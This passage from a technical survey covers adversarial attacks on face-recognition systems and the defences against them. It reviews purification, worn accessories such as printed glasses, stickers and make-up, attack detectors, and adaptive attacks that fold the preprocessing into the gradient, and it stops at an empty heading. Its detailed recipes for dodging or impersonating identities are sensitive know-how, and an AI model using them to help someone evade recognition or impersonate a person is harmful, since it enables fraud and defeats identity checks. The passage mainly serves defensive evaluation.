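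Dai and colleagues argue that DiffPure is weak because it starts from a noisy picture that still contains the perturbation. Their method smooths away fine detail, then adds new detail with a super-resolution model, which turns blurred pictures into sharp ones. They also noticed that about 38% of the images from a standard attack stopped working once their pixel values were converted to whole numbers, as ordinary image files require. A defence tested on such images is credited with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

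Memory limits once kept attackers from computing the full gradient through a purifier, but they no longer offer much protection because attackers can compute it one segment at a time. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) counts this method among the mature techniques for attacking image classifiers.

### Perturbations that survive purification

When people use image generators to protect their portraits, the generator itself can purify the image, even if no operator applies purification. The software converts the photograph into a noisy code, adjusts the code so that the resulting face resembles another person, and uses a diffusion model to generate the picture. The denoising steps tend to remove the adjustment because the model has learned to produce ordinary clean images.

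In *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025) counter this in two stages. They first adjust an extra input to the diffusion model at each denoising step until the model reproduces the original photograph accurately, so that it retains small details it would otherwise smooth away. They then fix these inputs and change the noisy code to bring the face's embedding closer to the target's on three recognisers. Another term in the optimisation keeps the layout of the face close to the original.

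On a fourth recogniser, with aligned crops and a nominal false-accept rate of 1%, the altered faces passed as the target in 79.2% of cases on average, compared with 51.1% for DiffProtect, an earlier diffusion method, and 4.6% for unaltered photographs. The first stage helped most when the process started from a noisier code, where purification is stronger.

These rates show that the alteration survives the generator that creates it. DiffPure in an operator's front end would add fresh noise and denoise the picture without the specially adjusted inputs. The changes to the face may be smooth and natural enough to survive that too, but this needs a separate test.

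*My Face Is Mine, Not Yours* (2025) comes closer to that situation. It perturbs portraits to protect them from face-swapping software. The process that creates the perturbation includes a round of adding noise and denoising, much as other attacks include alignment or JPEG compression.

A perturbation can also survive purification without being useful. HF-ADB, one of the four methods that Chen and colleagues tested, concentrates its changes in fine detail, and its rippled pattern often remained visible after DiffPure. But even before purification, it barely protected the person's identity, lowering the similarity from 0.69 to 0.65.

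### Features the person does not have

Blurring only removes information from a face image, but a generative purifier, such as a diffusion model, also adds some. Where noise has hidden the edge of an eyelid, the model generates an eyelid that fits the rest of the face, based on the people in its training data. The result looks sharp and natural, but the image doesn't show which features came from the photograph.

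Images can lose some individual detail even without an attack. Salar and colleagues observed that converting a photograph into a noisy code and back often made skin and hair smoother. Chen and colleagues warn that DiffPure can distort the structure of an image when it uses many steps.

Like detail lost to compression, invented features should mostly cause missed matches, so a dodger benefits if purification removes the perturbation but replaces part of the face. False matches could also increase if the model draws missing details from a narrow range of typical faces, because purified pictures of different people may become more alike and the old threshold would then accept too many strangers. People whose features are rare in the training data would probably be harmed most. These are predictions from how the models work, and an operator could check them by recalibrating the threshold on purified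 faces and comparing error rates between groups.

The damage lasts longest if the system keeps the purified portrait as its reference, as with an altered enrolment photograph. If it stores no other copy, an official reviewing the file has no original to check the invented features against.

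## Glasses, patches and make-up: alterations that are not noise

Filters and purifiers are designed to recover the photograph as it was before an attacker altered it. If the attacker wears the alteration, such as patterned glasses, a sticker or make-up, the camera records it together with the face, so no unaltered photograph exists. The attacks below target the recogniser and leave the face easy to detect, unlike the printed patches that hide a face from the detector.

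### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, first tried ordinary perturbations. Changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels fooled a recogniser. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, so a change that faint could not be printed and worn effectively.

The researchers therefore changed only the frames of a pair of glasses, which cover about 6.5% of the aligned image, and allowed large changes there. For impersonation, they searched for the pattern *r* that minimises

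Σ loss(*x* + *r*, target) + κ₁ · TV(*r*) + κ₂ · NPS(*r*)

The sum runs over about 30 photographs *x* of the wearer, so the pattern has to work on all of them. TV is total variation, and penalising it favours smooth patterns that a camera can capture. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. At each step, the software also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses shift on the nose.

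Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair, in a room without outside windows. The attack was white-box. One recogniser had to choose from 10 people and the other from 143. Two wearers dodged recognition in at least 97% of photographs. The third always dodged the 143-person recogniser but never the 10-person one, probably because nobody else in the 10-person recogniser's training data wore glasses. With larger frames, covering 10% of the image, the third wearer dodged it in 80% of photographs.

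For impersonation, each wearer had a randomly chosen target. The last column counts only photographs in which the recogniser gave the target a probability above a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90.

| Wearer | Names on the list | Target ranked first | Target above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C | 10 | 16.1% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 16.2% | 0% |
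| C | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold stopped the two weakest impersonations and had no effect on the two strongest. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the same researchers describe frames that are more robust and less conspicuous.

### Hat stickers and eye shadow

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked ArcFace with a rectangular colour sticker on the front of a hat. Their software simulates how the sticker bends around the forehead, adds it to a photograph of the wearer and warps the result to ArcFace's 112-pixel template. It varies each of these steps slightly during optimisation.

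Ten people, including three children, each wore a hat with a sticker made for them. The sticker usually lowered the similarity to their reference photograph by more than 0.5, compared with wearing the hat alone. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because it depends on the threshold, but nine of the ten people scored 0.2 or lower, which is below all the ArcFace thresholds they quote (0.328 to 0.823). The stickers were less effective against other recognisers and when the wearer's head tilted back, which made the sticker appear smaller in the image.

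In *Adv-Makeup*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried black-box impersonation with computer-generated eye shadow. They trained the generator on three recognisers and tested it on a fourth, at a nominal false-accept rate of 1%. On digital images, the attack succeeded for 6% to 22% of pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 23% to 64% of pairs from a collection of make-up portraits. The glasses attack succeeded for only 3% to 12% of the Labeled Faces in the Wild pairs, so patterns that work well against a known recogniser may transfer poorly to others. In a physical test with 20 people, eye shadow printed on temporary tattoos did better than hats or glasses against two commercial services.

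Make-up has also worked for dodging. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), a make-up artist copied a computed design onto each participant's face. The system identified participants in 47.6% of frames without make-up, 33.7% with random make-up and 1.2% with the computed design. The system was not hard to evade, since it failed to identify participants in more than half of the frames even without make-up.

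### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents a grey forehead patch that works for any wearer. The method needs no gradients. It adds random soft-edged blobs to the patch, measures the new similarity scores with ArcFace and keeps the blob that lowers them most.

Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, but still identified them correctly in about a third. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99% of frames.

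*Adversarial Camouflage* tested stripes and chevrons that people can paint on their faces in five to ten minutes. The researchers photographed 20 people with and without paint and tested ten recognisers, three of them transformers, a newer type of network. The table shows how accurately six of the recognisers matched photographs of the same person. The last column gives the accuracy when an image generator added the best pattern to other photographs.

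| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern, painted | Best pattern, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 16.8% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 31.0% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 44.2% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

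All three transformers stayed above 90% on painted faces. Network size doesn't explain the differences, since the smallest IResNet did best and the middle one worst. The simulation greatly exaggerated the effect, which is a reason to distrust success rates from simulated accessories.

The forehead patch was much more effective against ArcFace than the paint was against IResNet100, a similar network. One likely reason is that Kaznacheev and colleagues designed the patch using ArcFace's own scores, whereas the best paint pattern came from TransFace. The tests also differed. The patch had to make the wearer look more like a stranger in a large database, while the paint had to push similarity below a threshold, using well-lit photographs taken on the same day. Several painted participants also reported being unable to unlock their phones, which the researchers attribute to the phones' stricter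 threshold.

There seem to be no published tests of worn attacks on recognisers released since TransFace (2023) and EdgeFace (2024). The July 2026 survey *Face De-Identification* describes flat accessories as less effective against commercial systems.

### Why the front end lets the pattern through

A worn pattern covers a small area but can change it a lot. Under the weighted-sum explanation of adversarial images, changing 6.5% of the pixels by 24 levels has about the same effect as changing all of them by 1.5 levels, the median budget for dodging ArcFace in the white-box setting. This assumes that the pixels under the glasses matter as much as the others. Brightly printed frames can easily differ from skin or ordinary frames by more than 24 levels.

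The patterns are also broad and smooth, partly because cameras and printers lose fine detail, so blurring barely weakens them. A median filter wide enough to erase thin frames would also erase eyelids and eyebrows. The noise that DiffPure adds averages out over an area as large as a bold patch, so it doesn't hide the patch. DiffPure's training photographs also probably include people with glasses and make-up, so it is unlikely to remove either.

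Resampling disrupts fine perturbations but should have little effect on glasses or stickers. Every new photograph samples them at different positions, and the attacker has already averaged over many photographs or random changes of position, scale and lighting.

Alignment can even help the attacker. If the wearer steps back or tilts their head towards one shoulder, alignment restores the face's size and angle, which returns the patch to nearly the same place in the crop. Kaznacheev and colleagues relied on this when they designed their patch at one fixed position on aligned 112-pixel faces. None of these studies repeated its physical test without alignment, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It should be smaller when the wearer turns their head or raises their chin, because this changes how much of the object the camera sees.

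### Accessories compared with pixel-level noise

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared a PGD attack on the whole image, limited to 8/255, with three accessories that could take any colour: eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask printed with a coarse grid of coloured squares. The researchers added the accessories digitally, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for worn objects.

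The table gives dodging success rates. In the "list" tests, the recogniser chose from 100 known people. In the "pair" tests, it compared two embeddings, as most current systems do, at a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Recogniser and test | Attacker's knowledge | PGD | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace101, list | Full | 96% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| ArcFace101, list | None | 81% | 3% | 4% | 26% |
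| FaceNet, list | None | 83% | 13% | 1% | 30% |
| FaceNet, pair | None | 55% | 54% | 13% | 62% |
| VGGFace, list | None | 40% | 23% | 5% | 26% |
| VGGFace, pair | None | 26% | 79% | 56% | 67% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the target model, every type of attack nearly always worked. Without that knowledge, pixel-level noise transferred far better than accessories in tests that matched a face against a list of people. In tests that compared two faces, glasses and face masks worked about as well as noise against FaceNet and much better than noise against VGGFace. A defence that stops only noise would therefore leave face recognition systems seriously exposed to attacks that use accessories.

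Face masks were also the easiest attack to reuse across different faces. When the same pattern was applied to 20 faces, masks still succeeded in 56% to 91% of cases, depending on the recogniser, while PGD succeeded in at most 21%.

### Covering, refusing or removing the object

An operator could find the worn object and cover it with a neutral colour before recognition. Kaznacheev and colleagues came close to testing this when they used a rectangle without an optimised pattern as a control. In digital tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild, their patch defeated ArcFace in 80.7% of comparisons, and the plain rectangle in only 2.3%. For FaceNet, the rate fell from 86.4% to 15.9%, and for SphereFace, an older recogniser, from 98.9% to 29.4%. Covering the patch could therefore work well with a good recogniser, if the software finds the patch.

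Covering other objects may harm recognition more. Komkov and Petiushko found that the hat sticker worked best as close to the eyes as possible, and the forehead patch lost nearly all its effect without its lower edge, just above the eyebrows. Attackers gain most by altering the areas a recogniser relies on, and covering those areas also harms recognition most. Make-up has no clear outline, so the software might have to cover the whole eye region. An attacker could also try to fool the model that locates the object.

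Kang and colleagues placed random blocks over ordinary faces at five levels of severity. Averaged over those levels, AdaFace's accuracy on pairs of faces fell only from 99.8% to 98.4%, but ArcFace's fell from 99.5% to 94.6% and SphereFace's from 98.2% to 86.1%. Stricter thresholds would probably increase these losses.

Alternatively, the system could refuse any face that is partly covered. The three commercial services in the same study rejected 30% to 40% of the randomly covered faces. Tencent's service was right about 98.8% of the pairs it accepted but only 58.9% of all pairs. As with undetected faces, refusal works better at a door, where a visitor can remove a scarf and try again, than with a watchlist camera. A check for covered faces also cannot distinguish adversarial glasses frames from ordinary ones, so it would have to refuse everyone who wears glasses or let the attack through.

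Asking people to take off their glasses stops the eyeglass-frame attack and is practical at a staffed counter or when someone enrols. It does nothing about make-up, is unrealistic on a street, and inconveniences people who cannot see well without glasses. It would also do little to improve ordinary accuracy, because AdaFace still scored 99.3% when Kang and colleagues added glasses and a fringe to the faces. People who enrolled with glasses may match less well without them.

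Some developers instead retrain the recogniser on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. Tong and colleagues found that this protected VGGFace fairly well against glasses and stickers, which then succeeded less than 30% of the time. But patterned face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five retrained recognisers. For FaceNet, retraining cut the success of masks from 100% to 24% but gave much less protection against glasses and stickers.

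### What liveness checks can catch

A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, a screen or a mask. Sharif and colleagues note that these checks largely stop printed photographs and 3D-printed masks of other people. Someone in patterned glasses is alive and showing their own face, so asking them to blink or turn their head would not reveal the attack.

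The terminology hides this difference. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) and *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) both count adversarial glasses as presentation attacks, a category that also includes photographs and masks held up to the camera. Kilany and Mahfouz also list eyeglasses among spoof attacks. A product that has passed a presentation attack test may therefore never have been tested against patterned glasses, so a buyer would need to ask which objects the test included.

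Some anti-spoofing methods look for unusual materials or flat surfaces, so they may detect a worn object. *Face De-Identification* mentions this risk as a limitation of flat accessories. Attackers have responded with shaped ones, and *Adversarial Camouflage* cites a 3D-printed patterned mesh that can evade both the recogniser and anti-spoofing checks.

Make-up can defeat face recognition without any adversarial pattern. *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (2021) collected online pictures of people made up to look like someone else by apparently highly skilled make-up artists. Almost 70% of the impersonations succeeded at a fixed threshold. The make-up is worn by a live person and contains no computed perturbation for a filter to remove.

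## Adversarial detection before and after cleaning

An operator who uses an adversarial detector together with a filter or purifier has to decide which should run first.

Photographs vary in noise and compression, which a detector can mistake for tampering. Cleaning every photograph before detection makes the input more uniform, but it may erase evidence of an attack.

The best place to run a detector also depends on the attack. An image-scaling attack leaves its traces in the full-size photograph, so a detector for it has to run before resizing. A perturbation does harm only if it reaches the recogniser, so a detector can look for it in the aligned crop. If alignment has already disrupted the perturbation, the detector may miss it, but the attack has probably failed anyway.

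### Comparing an image with its filtered copy

Some detectors use both the original and a cleaned copy. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes the best-known method, which was designed for image classifiers. The classifier scores the image and a filtered copy of it. For an ordinary picture, the two answers should be nearly the same. If a perturbation caused the first answer, the filter may undo it, and the answers will differ. The detector adds up the differences:

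score = |*g*₁(*x*) − *g*₁(*x*′)| + |*g*₂(*x*) − *g*₂(*x*′)| + …

Here *x* is the image, *x*′ is the filtered copy, and *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are the probabilities the classifier gives to each label. If the classifier gives the original 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", but gives the copy 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2.

Different filters undo different perturbations, so the detector makes several copies of the image, each filtered by reducing the colour levels, applying a median filter or applying non-local means, and keeps the highest score. The operator sets the alarm threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of clean images score above it. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of attacks.

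| Images | Successful attacks detected | False alarms on new clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detector is weaker against FGSM, one of the simplest attacks, than its averages suggest. It caught only 21% of successful FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet, possibly because FGSM makes larger changes than the more refined attacks and the filters could not undo them. It also missed most failed attacks, catching only 20% to 25% of those that had not changed the classifier's answer.

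A face recogniser produces an embedding instead of probabilities, so a face-recognition version of the detector would measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original image and its filtered copy. The detection threshold would have to allow for the filter's effect on unaltered faces, since non-local means filtering alone lowered their similarity to 0.80 in Hurtik and Sochor's tests.

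### Detectors designed for faces

Some early face-specific detectors examined the recogniser's internal calculations. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) used a recogniser with 16 main blocks and measured, after each block, how far a photograph's features lay from the typical features of each of 500 people. The resulting 8,000 distances describe the photograph's path through the network. A second, much smaller network learned to distinguish the paths of clean and altered photographs. Massoli and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Goswami and colleagues, which compares the activity in each layer with its average over a set of training images.

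Deb, Liu and Jain (2020), in *FaceGuard*, used the pixels instead. They trained three networks together. A generator produces varied perturbations that stop a recogniser from matching a face, a detector learns to spot them, and a purifier learns to remove them. They also retrained older detectors and tested all the detectors on Labeled Faces in the Wild with six dodging attacks. AdvFaces, one of the six, mainly changes the eyes, nose and mouth. Half the images in each test were unaltered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

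| Detector | What it examines | PGD | AdvFaces | Warped faces | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceGuard | Pixels | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary two-class network | Pixels | 97.9% | 92.7% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Goswami's method | Internal features | 91.3% | 76.5% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| Massoli's method, better version | Internal features | 76.4% | 75.4% | 53.8% | 70.1% |

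The older detectors were trained on all six attacks, whereas FaceGuard was trained only on perturbations from its own generator. Deb and colleagues conclude that a recogniser's internal features mostly encode identity and contain little information about tampering. FaceGuard wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real photographs (0.3%), and tended to do so when the head was at an extreme angle. It missed 46 of 54,984 altered photographs, nearly all of them faces warped by moving the landmarks.

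FaceGuard's accuracy depends heavily on the variety of its training examples. When the detector learned only from perturbations that a finished generator had made in advance, its accuracy on AdvFaces fell from 99.8% to 52.0%, barely better than guessing. In the same study, an ordinary network trained on FGSM images failed to detect PGD attacks. High accuracy on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones. Kilany and Mahfouz report that most face-specific detectors have worked only when the set of people was small and the same in training and testing.

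FaceGuard also provides evidence about the order of detection and cleaning. It checks the aligned crop first and purifies it only if the detector flags it as adversarial. The table shows how many photographs of the same person ArcFace matched at a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000. The middle row covers five other purifiers, which clean every photograph.

| Defence | Both photographs unaltered | One photograph altered |
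|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 34.3% |
| Purify every photograph | 93.7% to 97.5% | 38.3% to 61.4% |
| FaceGuard, purify after an alarm | 99.8% | 77.5% |

Checking for attacks before purifying images spared nearly all genuine users the side effects of purification. The purifiers also differ in design, so the order of the steps doesn't explain the whole gap on altered photographs. Detection and purification complement each other because small perturbations are hard to detect but easy to remove, while large ones are easy to detect but hard to remove.

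### Successors since 2025

Recent research has moved towards detecting many kinds of face attack with one model, including printed photographs, replayed videos, deepfakes and adversarial images. *SUEDE* (2025) aims to replace separate detectors for each kind. Chen, Liu and colleagues warn in *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) that such detectors often overlook attacks that differ strongly from the usual patterns.

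Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance*, trained a detector on images paired with written descriptions of their flaws, such as a difference in skin tone between face and neck. The training images came from 10 attack methods and the test images from 30. The detector classified 90.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 86% to 88% for networks trained without text. These figures combine all kinds of attack, so they don't measure how well the detector finds faint perturbations, which have no visible flaw to describe.

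Other researchers combine detection with recognition. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) describes an earlier system that uses a network's middle layers to detect physical attacks and its last layer to recognise the person. Sharing the same features for both tasks had worked poorly because each task needs different information.

### Compression mistaken for an attack

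The most detailed recent evidence on filtering and detection comes from deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture is real or fake, rather than from face recognisers. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) entered a competition with 1,002 AI-generated faces, perturbed by at most 2/255 so that deepfake detectors would accept them as real. Their paper, *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, then investigates whether deepfake detectors can also reveal the perturbation.

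Cropping an altered image to the face can weaken the attack much more against some deepfake detectors than against others. One detection method therefore crops each image in three ways, records how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors change, and uses a classifier trained on the 24 changes. In a first test, it separated altered from clean images with an AUROC of 0.98.

The method then failed on the competition's test images, which had very different compression histories. The files had no record of their compression, so Kim and colleagues estimated JPEG quality from the visible edges of the 8 by 8 blocks.

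| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | Wrongly flagged as adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

Overall, the classifier wrongly flagged about 27% of these images. A controlled test pointed to the same cause. When the researchers recompressed 20 real photographs at qualities of 50, 70 and 80, the 24 answers changed in almost the same way as under attack. Noise, blur and rotation produced less similar changes.

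They next tried a network's internal features, measuring at five depths how far an image lay from the typical real and fake images, relative to the normal spread of each group. With 100 images per category, this method separated altered images perfectly from clean and JPEG-compressed ones. On the full test set, it detected none of the team's own 1,002 altered images. They had recalculated the normal spread from the larger and more varied collection, which made the average distance almost seven times as large, so the old decision rule no longer worked. None of the five corrections they tried detected more than 4.4% of the images.

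### The median-filter test

The third method is based on the same idea as feature squeezing. Kim and colleagues applied a 3 by 3 median filter and measured how much a deepfake detector's raw output changed. On altered images, one model's raw output changed by an average of 31 units, compared with 0.85 on real ones. They used the raw output because converting it to a probability can hide changes this large, since the probability is already almost exactly 0 or 1 after a fraction of that change.

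The study compared six deepfake detectors, all built on the image model CLIP and then trained further in different ways. EFFORT performed best. The table gives its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Source of the images | No added compression | After JPEG at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's competition entry | 0.98 | 0.79 |
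| Other AI-generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The 0.98 comes from the team's own attack, and Kim and colleagues expect results against other attackers to be closer to the 0.81 to 0.89 in the other rows. For face swaps, the AUROC was 0.85 after compression at quality 95, but fell to 0.69 at 80 and 0.47 at 70, which is no better than chance.

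Combining several filters recovered part of the loss at JPEG quality 80, raising the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.74 for face swaps and from 0.79 to 0.88 for the competition entry. The 5 by 5 median filter contributed most at this quality, whereas the 3 by 3 filter had been the most useful on uncompressed images. JPEG compression had already removed much of the finest detail, which left little for the smaller filter to detect. No combination worked at quality 70 or below.

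When no compression was added, the other five deepfake detectors did worse than EFFORT on all four sources, although all six are built on CLIP. The researchers had expected the detectors that changed CLIP least to give the clearest signal, but the results did not follow that pattern. So an operator cannot assume that a face recogniser would respond like EFFORT. The sensitivity to compression is more likely to carry over to face recognisers, because it comes largely from how JPEG and the median filter change the image.

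### How many alarms are real

Because attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95% of attacks. In a million photographs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks. If it also flags 6.7% of the clean photographs, as the cropping method did with lightly compressed images, it raises about 67,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 700 is real.

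The next table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million photographs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 87.2% (cropping method, strong compression) | 872,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 6.7% (cropping method, light compression) | 67,000 | 1 in 700 |
| 0.3% (FaceGuard, Labeled Faces in the Wild) | 3,100 | 1 in 33 |
| 0.01% (hypothetical) | 100 | 1 in 2 |

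The attack rate and the 95% detection rate are assumptions. If one photograph in 100 were an attack, one alarm in eight would be real at a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. A photo-sharing site where many people protect their portraits could have an attack rate that high, while a passport office might see far fewer attacks. AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so a high value doesn't guarantee that most alarms are real. *Feature Squeezing* limits false alarms to 5% because most real traffic is harmless, but at the original assumed attack rate, only about one alarm in 530 would be real.

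The effect of a false alarm depends on how the system responds. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, refusing every flagged photograph would by itself exceed NIST's recommended limit of 5% for wrongly rejected genuine attempts. Sending flagged photographs to staff would mean 67,000 checks per million genuine photographs. FaceGuard purifies flagged photographs, so a genuine user may still match after a false alarm.

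Asking for another photograph may not help, because a phone app that heavily compresses one photograph will probably do the same to the next. A live camera avoids this problem when the operator controls how it stores images.

### Original, cleaned copy or both

The three possible arrangements require different information about an image's compression history.

| The detector examines | Main advantage | Main weakness | What the operator needs to know about compression |
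|---|---|---|---|
| The original | All remaining evidence is intact | It may mistake compression for tampering | The quality of each image, to choose a suitable threshold |
| The cleaned copy | The input is more uniform | Cleaning may have removed the evidence | How strongly the image was compressed before cleaning |
| Both | No examples of attacks are needed | The difference may vanish after strong compression | The quality, to choose a filter and recognise images it cannot judge |

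A detector that sees only the original image could use a separate alarm threshold for each level of compression. File information is not enough to choose the threshold, because a photograph may have been compressed as a JPEG several times before someone saved it in another format. Estimating the compression from block edges, as Kim and colleagues did, works without a record of earlier compression, but resizing can blur or move those edges.

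Cleaning does not erase a photograph's compression history. If an operator recompresses every photograph at quality 80, any previously compressed at quality 50 will still lack the detail they lost then. The extra compression can also remove evidence from good photographs, as the lower AUROC values at quality 80 show.

Deb and colleagues trained FaceGuard's purifier partly to produce images that FaceGuard's detector classifies as real. The same detector's result on a purified image would therefore be weak evidence of whether the original was altered, or even of whether purification had worked.

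Because both copies come from the same file, comparing them cancels some of the differences between photographs, but not all. A median filter may change a face with visible block edges more than one without them, so clean images can still score differently depending on their compression.

There seem to be no published tests of all three arrangements on the same face recogniser. The evidence favours keeping the original image and running the detector before any irreversible cleaning. The recogniser can still receive a cleaned copy, and a comparison detector can use both. For strongly compressed images, the system should report that it cannot tell whether there was an attack, because compression may have removed the signs that would trigger an alarm. An attacker could exploit this by deliberately compressing a photograph, so the operator would also need a rule for these images, such as requiring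 a better copy.

### Attackers who target the detector too

An attacker who knows about a detector can search for an image that fools both the recogniser and the detector. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing this way on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They included the median filter in the gradient calculation. Reducing the number of colour levels gives no useful gradient, so they started from many random points and kept the images that still worked after the reduction.

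The attack succeeded on every test image. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an average length of 0.60 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 without the defence. If spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that size would change each pixel value by about 2.8 brightness levels, instead of 1.0. The detector rated the altered images as more normal than the originals, with average scores of 0.168 and 0.225 respectively (lower scores mean more normal).

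He and colleagues also combined three detectors unrelated to feature squeezing. To attack them together, they added an "adversarial" label to the classifier and made its score the highest whenever any detector flagged the image. An ordinary attack then only had to find an image that the classifier would give a wrong label other than "adversarial". The average perturbation needed grew from 0.11 to 0.18, or from about 0.5 to 0.8 brightness levels per value. The combination helped little, partly because the detectors shared weaknesses. Images made to evade one of the three also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

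The later version of *Feature Squeezing* states that the attack used an outdated alarm threshold of 0.3076. With the new threshold of 0.0029, the attack succeeded on 68% of handwritten digits, though many of the altered digits looked clearly suspicious. When the researchers limited the change to 30% of the pixel range, only 1% of attacks succeeded. But this response covers only handwritten digits, which are almost entirely black and white and so lose little when the number of brightness levels is reduced. It does not address the CIFAR-10 result, where much smaller changes were enough.

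The same researchers tried to make the detector unpredictable by choosing the cut-off between black and white at random, which reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. Optimising the attack against three possible cut-offs at once raised the rate to about 47% but distorted the digits even more. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks at stronger settings also evaded the detector, with little visible distortion.

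Comparison scores remain vulnerable in newer systems. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studied detectors that compress a picture with an image generator's autoencoder, restore it and compare the result with the original. A generated picture usually comes back almost unchanged, while a real one changes more. The researchers used PGD to make generated pictures change more too, so that the detectors would classify them as real. The attack worked against three detectors without being designed for any one of them, because all three rely on the same comparison. It also worked after compression and blurring.

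A detector can compare a face recogniser's embeddings of a photograph and its median-filtered copy. An attacker would try to keep the difference small by finding a perturbation that moves both embeddings in the same direction. An attack designed to survive JPEG compression might already do this without being adapted to the detector.

Kim and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who knew about it. They warn that relying on EFFORT alone creates a single point of failure, since an image designed to fool that model could evade both its deepfake check and the median-filter test. FaceGuard's published accuracy is similarly limited because none of the six attacks in its main test was designed to evade the detector.

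## Attacks designed around the preprocessing

Preprocessing can weaken an attack by accident, but it is a defence only if it still works when attackers expect it. The usual argument that it does has three premises:

- Perturbations are fragile, so almost any change to the image spoils them.
- The attacker does not know what the front end does to the image.
- An attacker who does know still cannot include the front end in the gradient calculation.

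A defence that relies on preprocessing to disrupt fragile perturbations must also keep the preprocessing secret or obstruct the attacker's calculations. Otherwise, an attacker can include the preprocessing in those calculations and look for a perturbation that survives it.

### Treating the front end and the recogniser as one function

A system with front end *g* and recogniser *f* turns a photograph *x* into the embedding *f*(*g*(*x*)). An adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, treats *f*(*g*(*x*)) as a single function and searches for photographs that mislead it. A perturbation made for *f* alone may fail because *f*(*g*(*x*)) is a different function, just as a perturbation made for one recogniser may fail against another. That failure is little evidence that a perturbation made for *f*(*g*(*x*)) would also fail.

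Useful preprocessing cannot block every perturbation, because it has to preserve the differences between faces. Its output must therefore respond to some changes in the photograph, and an attacker can use those changes.

Many front ends do not obstruct the gradient. Suppose *g* replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. Each pixel then contributes a ninth of its value to nine output pixels, so its gradient is the average of the recogniser's gradients at those nine positions. Neighbouring pixels share six of the nine, so their gradients tend to be similar and the attack produces a smooth pattern, which blurring leaves intact. The attacker doesn't need to know beforehand that smooth patterns survive. An attacker can also calculate gradients through resizing, pixel normalisation and alignment with known landmarks.

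### Replacing a missing gradient

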